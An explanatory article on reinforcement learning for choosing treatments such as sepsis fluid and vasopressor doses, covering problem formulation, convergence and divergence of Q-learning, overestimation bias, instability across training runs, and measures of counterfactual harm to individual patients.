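# Safety and convergence problems when reinforcement learning chooses treatments for patients who differ

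## How a treatment decision becomes a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions from numerical scores of the results of earlier ones. It suits problems where a choice has delayed effects and affects later choices. Many medical decisions are like this. An intensive care doctor changes drug doses as a patient's blood pressure moves, and the dose at noon affects what the patient will need at four. Someone who gets a badly timed walking suggestion from a health app may ignore the next one. Researchers have applied RL to both problems, hoping to fit treatment to the individual more closely than a fixed protocol can.

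Using reinforcement learning to choose treatments involves five difficulties. Patients differ in how they respond to the same treatment (heterogeneity), sometimes in ways that no measurement shows. Many treatments are possible at each decision, and hospital records contain few examples of most of them. Chance also affects outcomes, so one good or bad outcome is weak evidence about the dose that came before it. Training may fail to converge, meaning that the learned values never settle, or it may converge on a wrong answer. Finally, clinicians have to oversee the recommendations, and a doctor who cannot see the reasons for a dose may accept a bad one or reject a good one.

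### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluid alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so the patient also needs vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that sepsis is a recurring test case for RL because treatment is sequential, the stakes are high and large sets of records exist.

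The international guideline from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) suggests giving patients in shock at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. It recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. If the patient's tissues still receive too little blood after that first fluid, the guideline suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. RL researchers have tried to find a better rule for how much more fluid and how much vasopressor to give.

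To turn it into an RL problem they must first write it down in a fixed form. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give a typical version, built on a public database of intensive care records called MIMIC-III. They cut each patient's stay into steps, most often of four hours in this field. The **state** is what the system knows about the patient when it decides. Here it comes from 38 numbers per step, of which 33 change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five are fixed. The **action** is the treatment over the following step, and it combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor:

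| Level | Fluid over four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

That makes 25 actions, including giving neither. The bands are coarse enough that two litres and four litres of fluid count as the same action. Sun and Tang use at most 80 hours of any stay, which is enough time for twenty choices. Even with such coarse bands, twenty choices allow more than 10<sup>27</sup> different courses of treatment.

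The **transition** is the patient's move from one state to the next. Because responses vary by chance, it is described by a probability, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ will be in state $s'$ one step later. Nobody knows these probabilities for sepsis, and the records contain only samples from them. The **reward** is a number that scores what follows an action. Sun and Tang give a reward only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and 0 if not. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses +1 for survival and −1 for death.

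A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Doctors follow one too, if only implicitly. Their policy, the pattern of choices that produced the records, is called the behaviour policy. Sun and Tang estimate it by finding the recorded states most similar to a given one and counting how often doctors chose each dose in those states.

The last ingredient is the **discount factor**, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With Sun and Tang's value of 0.99, the +100 for surviving a course of twenty steps counts as about 83 at the first decision. If death scores −1, discounting makes a death on the third day count as slightly less bad than one on the first, but if death scores 0, the timing makes no difference. Sun and Tang also compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours by off-policy evaluation, which uses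 records of care under the clinicians' policy to estimate how another policy would perform. One- and two-hour steps gave the best results overall, though the ranking changed with the learning method.

### The Markov assumption

Most RL methods assume that, given the current state and action, the reward and the next state do not depend on anything that happened earlier. This is the Markov assumption, and a problem that satisfies it is a Markov decision process. The assumption can fail if the state holds only the latest reading. For example, a mean pressure of 60 mmHg has a different meaning in a patient whose pressure has just fallen from 80 than in one whose pressure is rising from 45, but the state would be the same for both.

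Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, reports a test of the Markov assumption on eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state held the past hour's average blood glucose, food intake and exercise, and the action was one of four levels of insulin. Two statistical tests rejected the assumption when the state covered one, two or three hours of history, but neither rejected it at four hours. On a scale where 0 is perfect control, the policy learned from one hour of history had an estimated score of −91, compared with −58 for two hours and −53 for four. Scores for longer histories showed no clear trend, as one would expect with so few patients.

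Researchers therefore usually add some history to the state. Sun and Tang train a neural network that compresses all measurements and doses so far into a short list of numbers. This helps only to the extent that the measurements reveal the patient's condition. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Prediction* that this condition is often not directly observable, because clinical data arrive at irregular times, have gaps, and reflect the underlying illness only indirectly. In such a problem, called partially observable, two patients may have the same computed state but need different doses.

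### Working backwards from the outcome

In the sepsis problem the only reward comes at the end, perhaps twenty decisions after the first dose. RL methods deal with the delay through the **Q-value**: the expected total of future rewards, discounted as above, if a given action is taken now and a given policy is followed afterwards. When the policy that follows is the best possible one, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

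$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Under the optimal policy, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward, $r(s,a)$, plus the discounted value of the best action in each possible next state, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. For any other policy, the value of the action that policy would take replaces the value of the best action.

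This example applies the equation to two decisions made four hours apart. The probabilities are illustrative, not clinical estimates. A patient's blood pressure is still low after the initial fluid, and the doctor can give either a large additional volume of fluid or a vasopressor with little fluid. The fluid restores the pressure of every such patient within four hours but leaves 40% of them with fluid in the lungs. The vasopressor restores pressure in 80% of patients, with clear lungs, and leaves 20% with low pressure.

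The calculation starts from the second decision. With +100 for survival and 0 for death, the Q-value of a final action is 100 times the chance of surviving after it. Let the best final action give 90 for a patient with restored pressure and clear lungs, 70 for one whose pressure is still low, and 50 for one with fluid in the lungs. Neither first action earns an immediate reward, so:

- large volume of fluid: 0.99 × (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50) = 73.3
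- vasopressor: 0.99 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70) = 85.1

A program that scored doses by blood pressure four hours later would choose the fluid, which never fails on that measure. Under the Bellman equation, the vasopressor has the higher value, because deaths after the second decision lower the value of the first. If only 20% of patients with fluid in the lungs survived, the value of the early fluid would drop further, to 61.4. That value also depends on later treatment. If doctors kept giving fluid to patients whose lungs were already filling, and 30% of those patients survived instead of the 50% that the best action would achieve, the same first dose would be worth 65.3.

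In practice, a program must learn these values without knowing the probabilities. It starts with arbitrary Q-values and goes through the recorded transitions, each time moving the value of the recorded action towards the reward plus the discounted best value at the next state. Over many passes, a death gradually changes the values of earlier doses. With 38 measurements, almost no state occurs twice, so a neural network usually estimates the Q-values by generalising from similar states. The Q-values converge to the correct ones only under certain mathematical conditions, which a neural network trained on hospital records may not meet.

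Statisticians have worked on the same problem under the name **dynamic treatment regimes**. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define such a regime as a sequence of decision rules, one for each decision point, that tailor treatment to a patient's changing condition. The standard calculation is the one just shown. It fits a model of the outcome at the last stage, takes the best action there, and uses that action's value as the outcome to predict at the stage before. Each rule can use the patient's whole history, so the method does not need the Markov assumption.

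This tradition is also more explicit about two requirements for the data. Patients with any particular history must have some chance of receiving each admissible treatment. Given the recorded history, the doctor's choice must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. RL on hospital records has similar requirements, whether or not a study states them. Zhao warns against treating a Markov decision process as proof that the second requirement holds. Wang and Tom define the optimal regime as the one with the best average result if the whole population followed it, but a policy can raise that average while some patients do worse.

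### Learning from records and learning on patients

**Online RL** learns while treating patients, updating its policy with each new response. **Offline RL** learns from existing records, without giving any new treatment during learning. The best-known successes of RL outside medicine came from programs that could act, fail and try again at will. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, started from random moves and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Because the rules of chess determine which position follows each move, AlphaZero could play all these games inside a computer, where losing did no harm.

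A hospital has no such rules for the human body, and it has far fewer patients than AlphaZero had games. The AI Clinician, a prominent RL system for sepsis, learned from the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. AlphaZero played about 2,600 times as many games.

The deeper obstacle is that an online program has to explore, which means trying actions of uncertain value to find out how good they are. One simple method is to pick an action at random every so often. In the sepsis problem, a random pick could mean giving two litres of fluid to a patient with a failing heart. Safety largely rules out online exploration in healthcare, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and most work on treatment is offline.

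Offline learning avoids experimenting on patients, but it also loses the correction that experiments provide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the main danger as actions that are missing from the data, because the program must still estimate their consequences. In the two-step case, suppose no recorded patient with fluid in the lungs ever received a certain dose, and the neural network wrongly gives that dose a value of 95. Because the Bellman equation takes the maximum value, the error spreads to the earlier decision. The value of the large early volume of fluid rises from 73.3 to 91.1, and the fluid now looks better than the vasopressor. AlphaZero would have tried the equivalent move, lost the game and lowered its estimate, but an offline program cannot test the dose, so the error remains.

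Online learning is used where mistakes do little harm. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HeartSteps, a system that decides whether to send a walking suggestion to a person's phone. Its developers have deployed it four times, first with sedentary adults, then twice with adults with high blood pressure, and then with adults with obesity. Data from one group may fit the next poorly, which is a reason to keep learning during each deployment. Exploration is still limited, because each person provides only a few responses and can delete the app if they tire of the prompts.

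### Advice, direct control and prompts

The harm from a wrong action depends on the safeguards between the policy and the patient. Zhao argues that actions should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible they are.

Most sepsis systems are meant to advise a clinician, who may follow, change, delay or ignore a suggested dose. The patient's treatment then comes from a joint policy of clinician and program, which can produce better or worse results than the program alone. Testing therefore needs to cover the clinician's reactions as well as the program's doses.

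A policy can also control a device or a dose directly, such as the infusion rate of an anaesthetic. No one reviews each action before it takes effect, and a drug already in the bloodstream is hard to remove. Under Zhao's principle, these systems need the strongest evidence before use and the closest oversight during use.

A person can ignore a badly timed suggestion from a system such as HeartSteps, so Zhao accepts cautious online learning on the users themselves. This makes randomised evidence much easier to collect than in intensive care. However, the reward in such studies is often a short-term change in behaviour, such as a walk taken soon after a message, and more walks in the following hour do not establish better health a year later.

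## Theory: when learning converges and when it does not

Training can fail in three ways, and only divergence, in which the Q-values grow without limit, is easy to notice. If survival scores +100 and death 0, no true Q-value can exceed 100, so a developer who finds a value of 4,000 knows that the run has failed. Divergence would harm patients only if nobody checked the Q-values, in which case doses would depend on which diverging value happened to be largest.

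Training can also be unstable. It starts from random numbers, which are set by a single number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed, or in a setting such as the size of the learning steps, can both produce plausible Q-values but recommend different doses. A developer who trains only once won't see this. If two hospitals used different runs, a patient might get a litre of fluid at one and a vasopressor at the other, with no medical reason for the difference.

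Training can also converge on a wrong policy. The value estimates stop changing and repeated runs may even agree, so training looks successful to the developer. Patients in the same condition then receive the same wrong dose every time. Many people with septic shock die even with good care, so the extra deaths would be hard to notice at the bedside.

### What the convergence proof requires

Q-learning is the basic method for learning Q-values from samples. After each step it changes one value:

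$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old value moves towards it. In the earlier two-decision example, suppose the vasopressor's current value is 80 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If one patient's pressure is restored, a state worth 90, the target is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 and the value rises to 80.9. If the next patient's pressure stays low, a state worth 70, the target is 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 and the value falls to 79.7.

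With probability 1, these values converge to the correct ones if the problem satisfies the Markov assumption, the discount factor is below 1, and three further conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the program keeps a separate value for each pair in a table.
- The program tries every state-action pair without end.
- The step sizes shrink, but not too fast: $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$.

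*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bases its convergence proof on step sizes of this kind. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualifies. The sequence 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrinks too fast, because its steps add up to only about 1.64 and learning can stall before a value has moved far enough. With a constant step of 0.1, the value keeps fluctuating with chance variation in patients' outcomes, as it did between 80.9 and 79.7.

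In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) gives a version of the theorem with a proof that a computer has checked line by line. Such checking is useful in this field, where Zhang points to a peer-reviewed paper on off-policy learning whose major result turned out to be entirely wrong. In Zhang's theorem, a fixed policy gathers the data. It can be a poor policy, provided that it can lead from every state-action pair to every other and does not run in a fixed cycle. In theory, then, an algorithm can learn a good policy from the choices of mediocre doctors, as long as those doctors keep trying every treatment in every patient state indefinitely.

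That condition is the first to fail with hospital records. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) sorted patients' measurements into a few hundred states and had to limit the choice of doses in each, because not all 25 were available in every state. Replaying the same records thousands of times adds no patients. Suppose a certain final dose saves 80% of patients in some state, but all four patients who received it survived. This would happen by chance 41% of the time. Every replay then moves the dose's learned value closer to 100, and it converges there.

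The next condition to fail is the table, because a neural network shares its parameters across all states instead of keeping a separate entry for each. Sorting patients into groups, as Böck and colleagues did, restores the table, but it gives one value to patients who differ, and the groups may no longer satisfy the Markov assumption. The developer fully controls only the step sizes. Even online learning could not provide endless trials, since exploration on patients has to stay limited.

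### How values grow without limit

Q-values can diverge when learning combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. Function approximation uses shared parameters instead of a table. Bootstrapping updates one estimate from another, as the Bellman equation does, without waiting for the final outcome. Off-policy data come from a policy other than the one under study. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, named this combination the **deadly triad**. Offline RL with a neural network normally involves all three.

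An example that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, take from work of 1997 needs only two states. State A leads to state B, and B mostly leads back to itself. There is no reward anywhere, so both true values are 0. The approximation has a single adjustable weight, $w$, and gives A the value $w$ and B the value $2w$. It could represent the truth perfectly, with $w = 0$. Now let the program update only A. The target is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, so

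$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w.$$

Whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2, each update pushes $w$ further from 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so $w$ doubles in about seven updates. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 11,500 after a hundred updates. Raising A's value towards B's also raises B's value by twice as much, so the target rises faster than the estimate.

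Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. With separate table entries, A's value would move to 0.99 times B's value and stay there. Without bootstrapping, the program would use the actual total reward, 0, as its target, and $w$ would shrink by a tenth at each update. With on-policy data, the program would update B as often as the process visits it, and each update of B would shrink $w$ slightly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 25 updates of B are needed to cancel one of A.

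Whether $w$ converges therefore depends on the mix of states in the data. If the two states appear equally often, $w$ grows for every $\gamma$ above 5/6, the threshold that *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning* (2022) gives for an example with the same two features. The usual discount factor for sepsis, 0.99, is far above this threshold. However, *TD Convergence* (2023) shows that in a closely related example, learning with off-policy data always converges if A's share of the updates is small enough.

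Hospital records can produce a bad mix when a new policy would leave patients in a condition that doctors usually treated at once, because the records show many patients entering the condition and few remaining in it. The stage-by-stage calculation from the literature on dynamic treatment regimes avoids this problem because it fits a separate model for each decision, so no estimate can feed back into itself. Errors may still accumulate from stage to stage, but only over a fixed number of stages.

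To test how often neural networks diverge in practice, Van Hasselt's group trained variants of a well-known game-playing network on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The group called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence, and it occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often exceeded a million before falling back below 100, but none became infinite. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to the group's expectations.

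The Atari programs kept playing and collecting new data while they learned, which a program trained on old records cannot do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) argues that the two-state case is not an isolated example and cites experiments in which neural networks behaved the same way. Still, the Atari results suggest that developers of clinical programs should take the easy precaution of logging the largest Q-value throughout training, because a run that passed through absurd values may look normal at the end.

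### Why the best-looking dose is overrated

Q-values can be badly wrong while still looking plausible. The target in Q-learning includes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to have a positive error. This is called **maximisation bias**. Suppose that all the available actions are truly worth 0 and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of five estimates is then about 1.16 on average. With 25 actions, the number of dose combinations in the usual sepsis problem, it is about 1.97.

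The bias favours treatments that doctors seldom gave. Suppose five of the 25 doses have errors of standard deviation 1, and each of the other twenty was given to a ninth as many patients, so its errors are three times as large. The highest estimated value among the common doses is still 1.16, but among the rare ones it is 5.6. A policy that picks the highest estimate will mostly recommend rare doses, only because fewer patients received them and their estimates are less precise.

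Bootstrapping then carries the bias back from each decision to the one before. For example, a course of treatment might have twenty decisions, with all 25 doses equally good at each one and an independent error in every estimate with a standard deviation of one point on the 100-point survival scale. Each step back adds about two points of bias, slightly reduced by discounting. By the first decision, errors that would hardly matter in a single decision have made the values about 34 points too high, which is more than the effect of most treatments.

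Learning from fixed records adds **extrapolation error**, the error in the network's value estimates for doses missing from the records. The Bellman update copies this error into the value of the previous decision, as in the earlier example of a missing dose wrongly valued at 95. Because the update uses only the highest value, it leaves out a missing dose that the network undervalues, but it always copies an overestimate large enough to make that dose's value the highest.

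The copied error can also come round again. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) works through a small offline problem in which extrapolated values feed back into the update. In effect, the network values a missing action at $\beta$ times the value $w$ of a recorded one, and with no reward the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma\beta - 1)w.$$

This is the two-state example again, with a missing action in place of state B. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value grows without limit once $\beta$ exceeds 1.01, so it diverges if an unrecorded dose looks just over 1% better than a recorded one. The value diverged even though the dataset contained every step of the best course of action. Momentum and the other common refinements of gradient descent made no difference, because none of them changes the direction of the update.

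Researchers have since measured overestimation in stroke records, and conservative algorithms deliberately lower the estimated values of rare actions. A blunter precaution is to forbid actions that do not appear in the records. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, allowed its policy to recommend only levels of treatment intensity that doctors had used, and still described the policy as only a source of hypotheses. This restriction offers limited protection, because a level that is common across all patients may be almost never used for patients in a particular state.

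### What the remedies guarantee

The most common remedy for divergence is a target network, a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while and supplies the values in the target. Let $\theta$ be the frozen weight in the two-state example. Training on state A now makes $w$ converge to $2\gamma\theta$, or 1.98 times $\theta$. The program then copies $w$ into $\theta$ and trains again, so the weight still almost doubles with every copy. Freezing slows the divergence but does not prevent it. Even so, the methods with target networks were the most stable in the Atari experiments.

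Proofs of convergence have required additions to the method. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) added a penalty on large weights and a limit on their size, and proved convergence for linear approximation, in which a value is a weighted sum of features. In the two-state example, a penalty of strength $\eta$ brings $w$ to $1.98\,\theta/(1+\eta)$, so the weight shrinks from copy to copy once $\eta$ exceeds 0.98. This is harmless here because the right answer is 0, but in other problems the penalty also lowers values that should be high. The method converges to a penalised answer, and the theorem for evaluating a fixed policy limits how far that answer can be from the true one.

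*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) caps the values and proves that linear Q-learning is then stable and approaches the optimal values, apart from the error that the approximation introduces. That error and the data still matter. If the two-state example has a cap of 100 but still updates only state A, a positive $w$ stops growing and converges to 99, although the true value is 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the wrong value looks reasonable.

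Experts agree less about neural networks. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) proves that a target network can guarantee convergence even with off-policy data and nonlinear approximation, given certain regularity conditions and a well-tuned interval between copies. Kang doubts that anyone can verify the necessary assumptions for a neural network in practice. He adds that a target network makes learning steadier but does not change what it converges to, so a network that cannot represent the true values will converge to something else. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), a general treatment of such algorithms, still describes the theory of Q-learning with function approximation as incomplete, and the developer of a sepsis system cannot currently cite a theorem that covers it.

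Double Q-learning is designed to reduce maximisation bias. It uses one set of estimates to choose the action that looks best and another to estimate that action's value. If the two sets have independent errors, the error that made the action look best does not inflate its estimated value. In the example with 25 worthless actions, the average estimate for the chosen action falls from 1.97 to 0. When the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the value of the best one, because it sometimes chooses an inferior action and estimates its lower value correctly.

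The argument depends on the two sets of estimates having independent errors. In the usual version for neural networks, the second set comes from the target network, an older copy of the first that learned from the same records. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, four fifths of the bias would remain, about 1.6. For doses that appear nowhere in the records, both copies may well make the same mistake. The argument also concerns only bias and does not prove that learning converges. In the Atari runs, however, a variant that separated choice from valuation, without using the target network for the valuation, reduced soft divergence from 61% of runs to 33%.

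Distributional RL learns the probability of each possible total reward, whereas ordinary Q-learning learns only the average. A doctor could use this to tell a dose with a reliably moderate result from one that cures some patients and kills others. Böck and colleagues, who applied it to sepsis, used a table of states because the convergence properties of deep RL are "largely unknown". For a table with a fixed list of possible totals (they used 51, from −100 to 100), distributional Q-learning provably converges to an approximation of the true distribution, and a longer list gives a closer approximation. However, they used a faster variant, and the proof they cite for it covers only the evaluation of one fixed policy. Their purpose was to find the best policy, and for that they relied on experiments.

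### The same records, different doses

The clearest evidence of instability in a clinical problem comes from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), which retrained a sepsis network from different random starts. The resulting policies distributed fluid and vasopressors quite differently, but their estimated Q-values were similar and so didn't help in choosing among them. The policies disagreed more when the reward was further in the future. The random start also had a large effect when the state left out the patient's earlier treatment.

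Newer studies have found similar problems elsewhere. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, which trained its model on the records of hospital patients with acute breathlessness, identifies sensitivity to hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) as a key obstacle. Developers usually choose these settings by holding back part of the data and seeing which settings do best on it. The study cites Nie and colleagues, who found that the result depends on which patients are held back and proposed repeating the split several times.

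Results can vary between training runs even when a program is not limited to fixed records. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), a program learned on simulated patients how to assign doses in early drug trials, so its supply of new data was unlimited. After training had levelled off, the share of simulated trials that ended with the correct dose still ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across five random seeds, a difference of 43 trials per thousand. That range is wider than chance in the test set would explain.

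Comparisons between algorithms are also unreliable. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 160,000 policies on 114 datasets, none chosen specifically to represent medicine. No algorithm was best on every dataset, and careful tuning often changed the ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that several well-known improvements on a benchmark of Atari games vanished or reversed once researchers accounted for variation between runs. If a clinical study trains a new method once and it beats an untuned rival, that is very little evidence that the method is better. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, found that common algorithms also performed inconsistently when simulated patients varied in clinically realistic ways.

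Some clinical systems are steadier. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reports the same pattern of results with five seeds. The policy in *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, which chooses the next game in a therapy session, had almost stopped changing by the end of training in each of ten runs. But every run used the same assumed table of transition probabilities, so this convergence doesn't show that the policy's recommendations are right. When the researchers changed the table's entries by 0.05 to 0.15 and derived the policy again, some of the recommendations changed.

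One response is to show the disagreement to the clinician. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), which covers single treatment decisions rather than sequences, addresses the problem that different methods trained on the same data give conflicting recommendations for the same patient. Its policies return a set of treatments, and the set is larger where the data don't show which treatment is better. For a sepsis patient, the policy might recommend either of two doses, which is less convenient than a single answer but probably reflects the evidence more accurately.

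### What a flat training loss leaves out

Developers often stop training when the loss stops falling. The loss is the average squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target over the recorded steps, so a flat loss means that the network has stopped getting closer to its targets. But the network also produces those targets, so its values can still diverge. In the two-state example with a target network, the loss on state A falls to 0 before every copy, while $w$ almost doubles from one copy to the next.

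The size of the loss is also hard to interpret. Kang shows that the expected loss is the squared error in the Bellman equation plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value. In the vasopressor example, the drug leads to a state worth 90 in 80% of patients and to one worth 70 in the rest, so its correct Q-value is 85.1. The variance is 64, so the expected loss at this step is about 63 even though the values are correct. A network that gave both next states a value of 86 would also arrive at 85.1, but its loss at this step would be zero because it failed to distinguish patients whose pressure had recovered from those whose pressure had not.

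Böck and colleagues' sepsis study shows that a learned policy can perform much worse on new data even after learning has converged. They built one simulator from 80% of their patient records and another from the remaining 20%, trained a policy on the first, and ran 10,000 simulated patients through each. When recovery meant surviving 90 days, 99.8% of patients recovered under the learned policy in the training simulator. In the test simulator, 88.8% recovered, compared with 85.4% under the clinicians' policy, and this difference is the basis for the word "superhuman" in the paper's title. When recovery meant surviving 28 days, almost 100% recovered under the learned policy in the training simulator, but only 87.1% did in the test simulator, compared with 89.6% under the clinicians' policy.

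The algorithm had found a nearly perfect policy for the simulator it was given. But the two simulators had considerably different transition probabilities, so a dose that was good in one could be bad in the other. The policy reflected which patients in the larger set of records happened to survive, as well as whatever the algorithm had learned about sepsis.

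## Theory: patients who differ and responses that vary by chance

Even if training converged to the correct Q-values, the dose with the best average result in a state could be wrong for many patients in that state.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who each have either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery for everyone at both steps gives a total outcome of 18 + 12 = 30, the highest that any policy based on the patients' state can reach. Yet at each step two of the four would have done better on medication. If all four have surgery at the first step and medication at the second, the total is 18 + 11 = 29, and the share of decisions that leave a patient worse off falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Choosing surgery over medication at the second step therefore adds one point to the total but leaves two patients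 worse off. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) has a similar case with ten people, in which treating everyone because the average effect is positive harms five of them.

The **harm rate** of an action is the share of patients who do worse under it than they would have under a stated alternative. In the surgery example, the alternative is medication. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which is the average size of the loss, counting patients who lose nothing as zero.

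Both measures compare only the immediate outcomes of a single decision, which limits their use in sepsis. If the only reward is survival at the end of the stay, all earlier doses and their alternatives have an immediate outcome of 0. The harm rate would then be zero even if one of those doses killed patients a day later. A developer would need either a definition of harm that covers the rest of the stay or an intermediate score, such as blood pressure, which can mislead.

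### Why no data set contains the harm rate

Nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment and compare the results. A randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it does not show which outcomes under the two treatments belong to the same patient.

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data determine the harm rate only in degenerate cases, such as when all patients with the same measurements have the same outcome under one of the treatments. Otherwise the data give only a range. Suppose 20% of patients die under an old treatment and 18% under a new one. The new treatment may save 2% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save all of the 20% who would have died and kill 18% who would have lived. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so the harm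 rate could be anything from 0 to 18%.

Measurements that predict the outcome can narrow the range. For example, a blood test might identify a tenth of the patients as so ill that 90% of them die under either treatment. Only 10% of that group would have survived on the old treatment, so the new one can kill at most that 10%, or 1% of all patients. If 10% of the remaining patients die under the new treatment, it can kill at most another 9% of all patients. The upper limit falls from 18% to 10%, which is still five times the average benefit.

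For outcomes on a continuous scale, Li and colleagues assume that a patient's two possible outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. The harm rate of action $a$ relative to the alternative $a'$ is then

$$\text{HR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the mean outcome, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The correlation $\rho$ describes how far the patients who do well under one treatment are the same patients who would do well under the other. If the action improves the mean outcome by 1 and the standard deviation is 2 under each treatment, the formulas for harm rate and harm value give:

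| Assumed correlation | Harm rate | Average loss among those harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 36% | 1.9 |
| −0.5 | 39% | 2.4 |

The observed data would be the same in every row. At a correlation of exactly 1, every patient would gain 1 and nobody would be harmed. Doctors may have reasons to expect a positive correlation, since frail patients tend to do badly under any treatment. But no amount of data on these two treatments can confirm a particular value, so Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several values.

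### Subtracting harm from the reward

Their method for learning a safer policy has two stages. The program first estimates the mean and standard deviation of the outcome for each action in each state, puts them into the formula with an assumed $\rho$, and subtracts a penalty from every recorded outcome:

$$R = Y - \beta \cdot \text{HR}$$

It then learns from the adjusted outcomes by fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits its model of the Q-values each round. The number $\beta$ sets how much average benefit the developer will give up to avoid harm. In the four-patient example, surgery at the second step adds 0.25 to the average outcome and has a harm rate of 1/2, so any $\beta$ above 0.5 changes the choice to medication. The penalty changes only the rewards, so developers can combine it with other offline algorithms.

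Li and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy for the penalised objective. The shortfall depends on errors in the harm rates, on errors in fitting the Q-values and on the arbitrary starting values. More data reduces the fitting errors, and more iterations remove the influence of the starting values, but neither corrects a wrong $\rho$. The proof assumes that Q-values are a weighted sum of features, so it does not cover the neural network used in the experiments. It also assumes that the records cover those features and that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. The limit on the fitting error contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 1,000 at the discount factor of 0.9 used in these experiments and a million at the 0.99 common in sepsis work.

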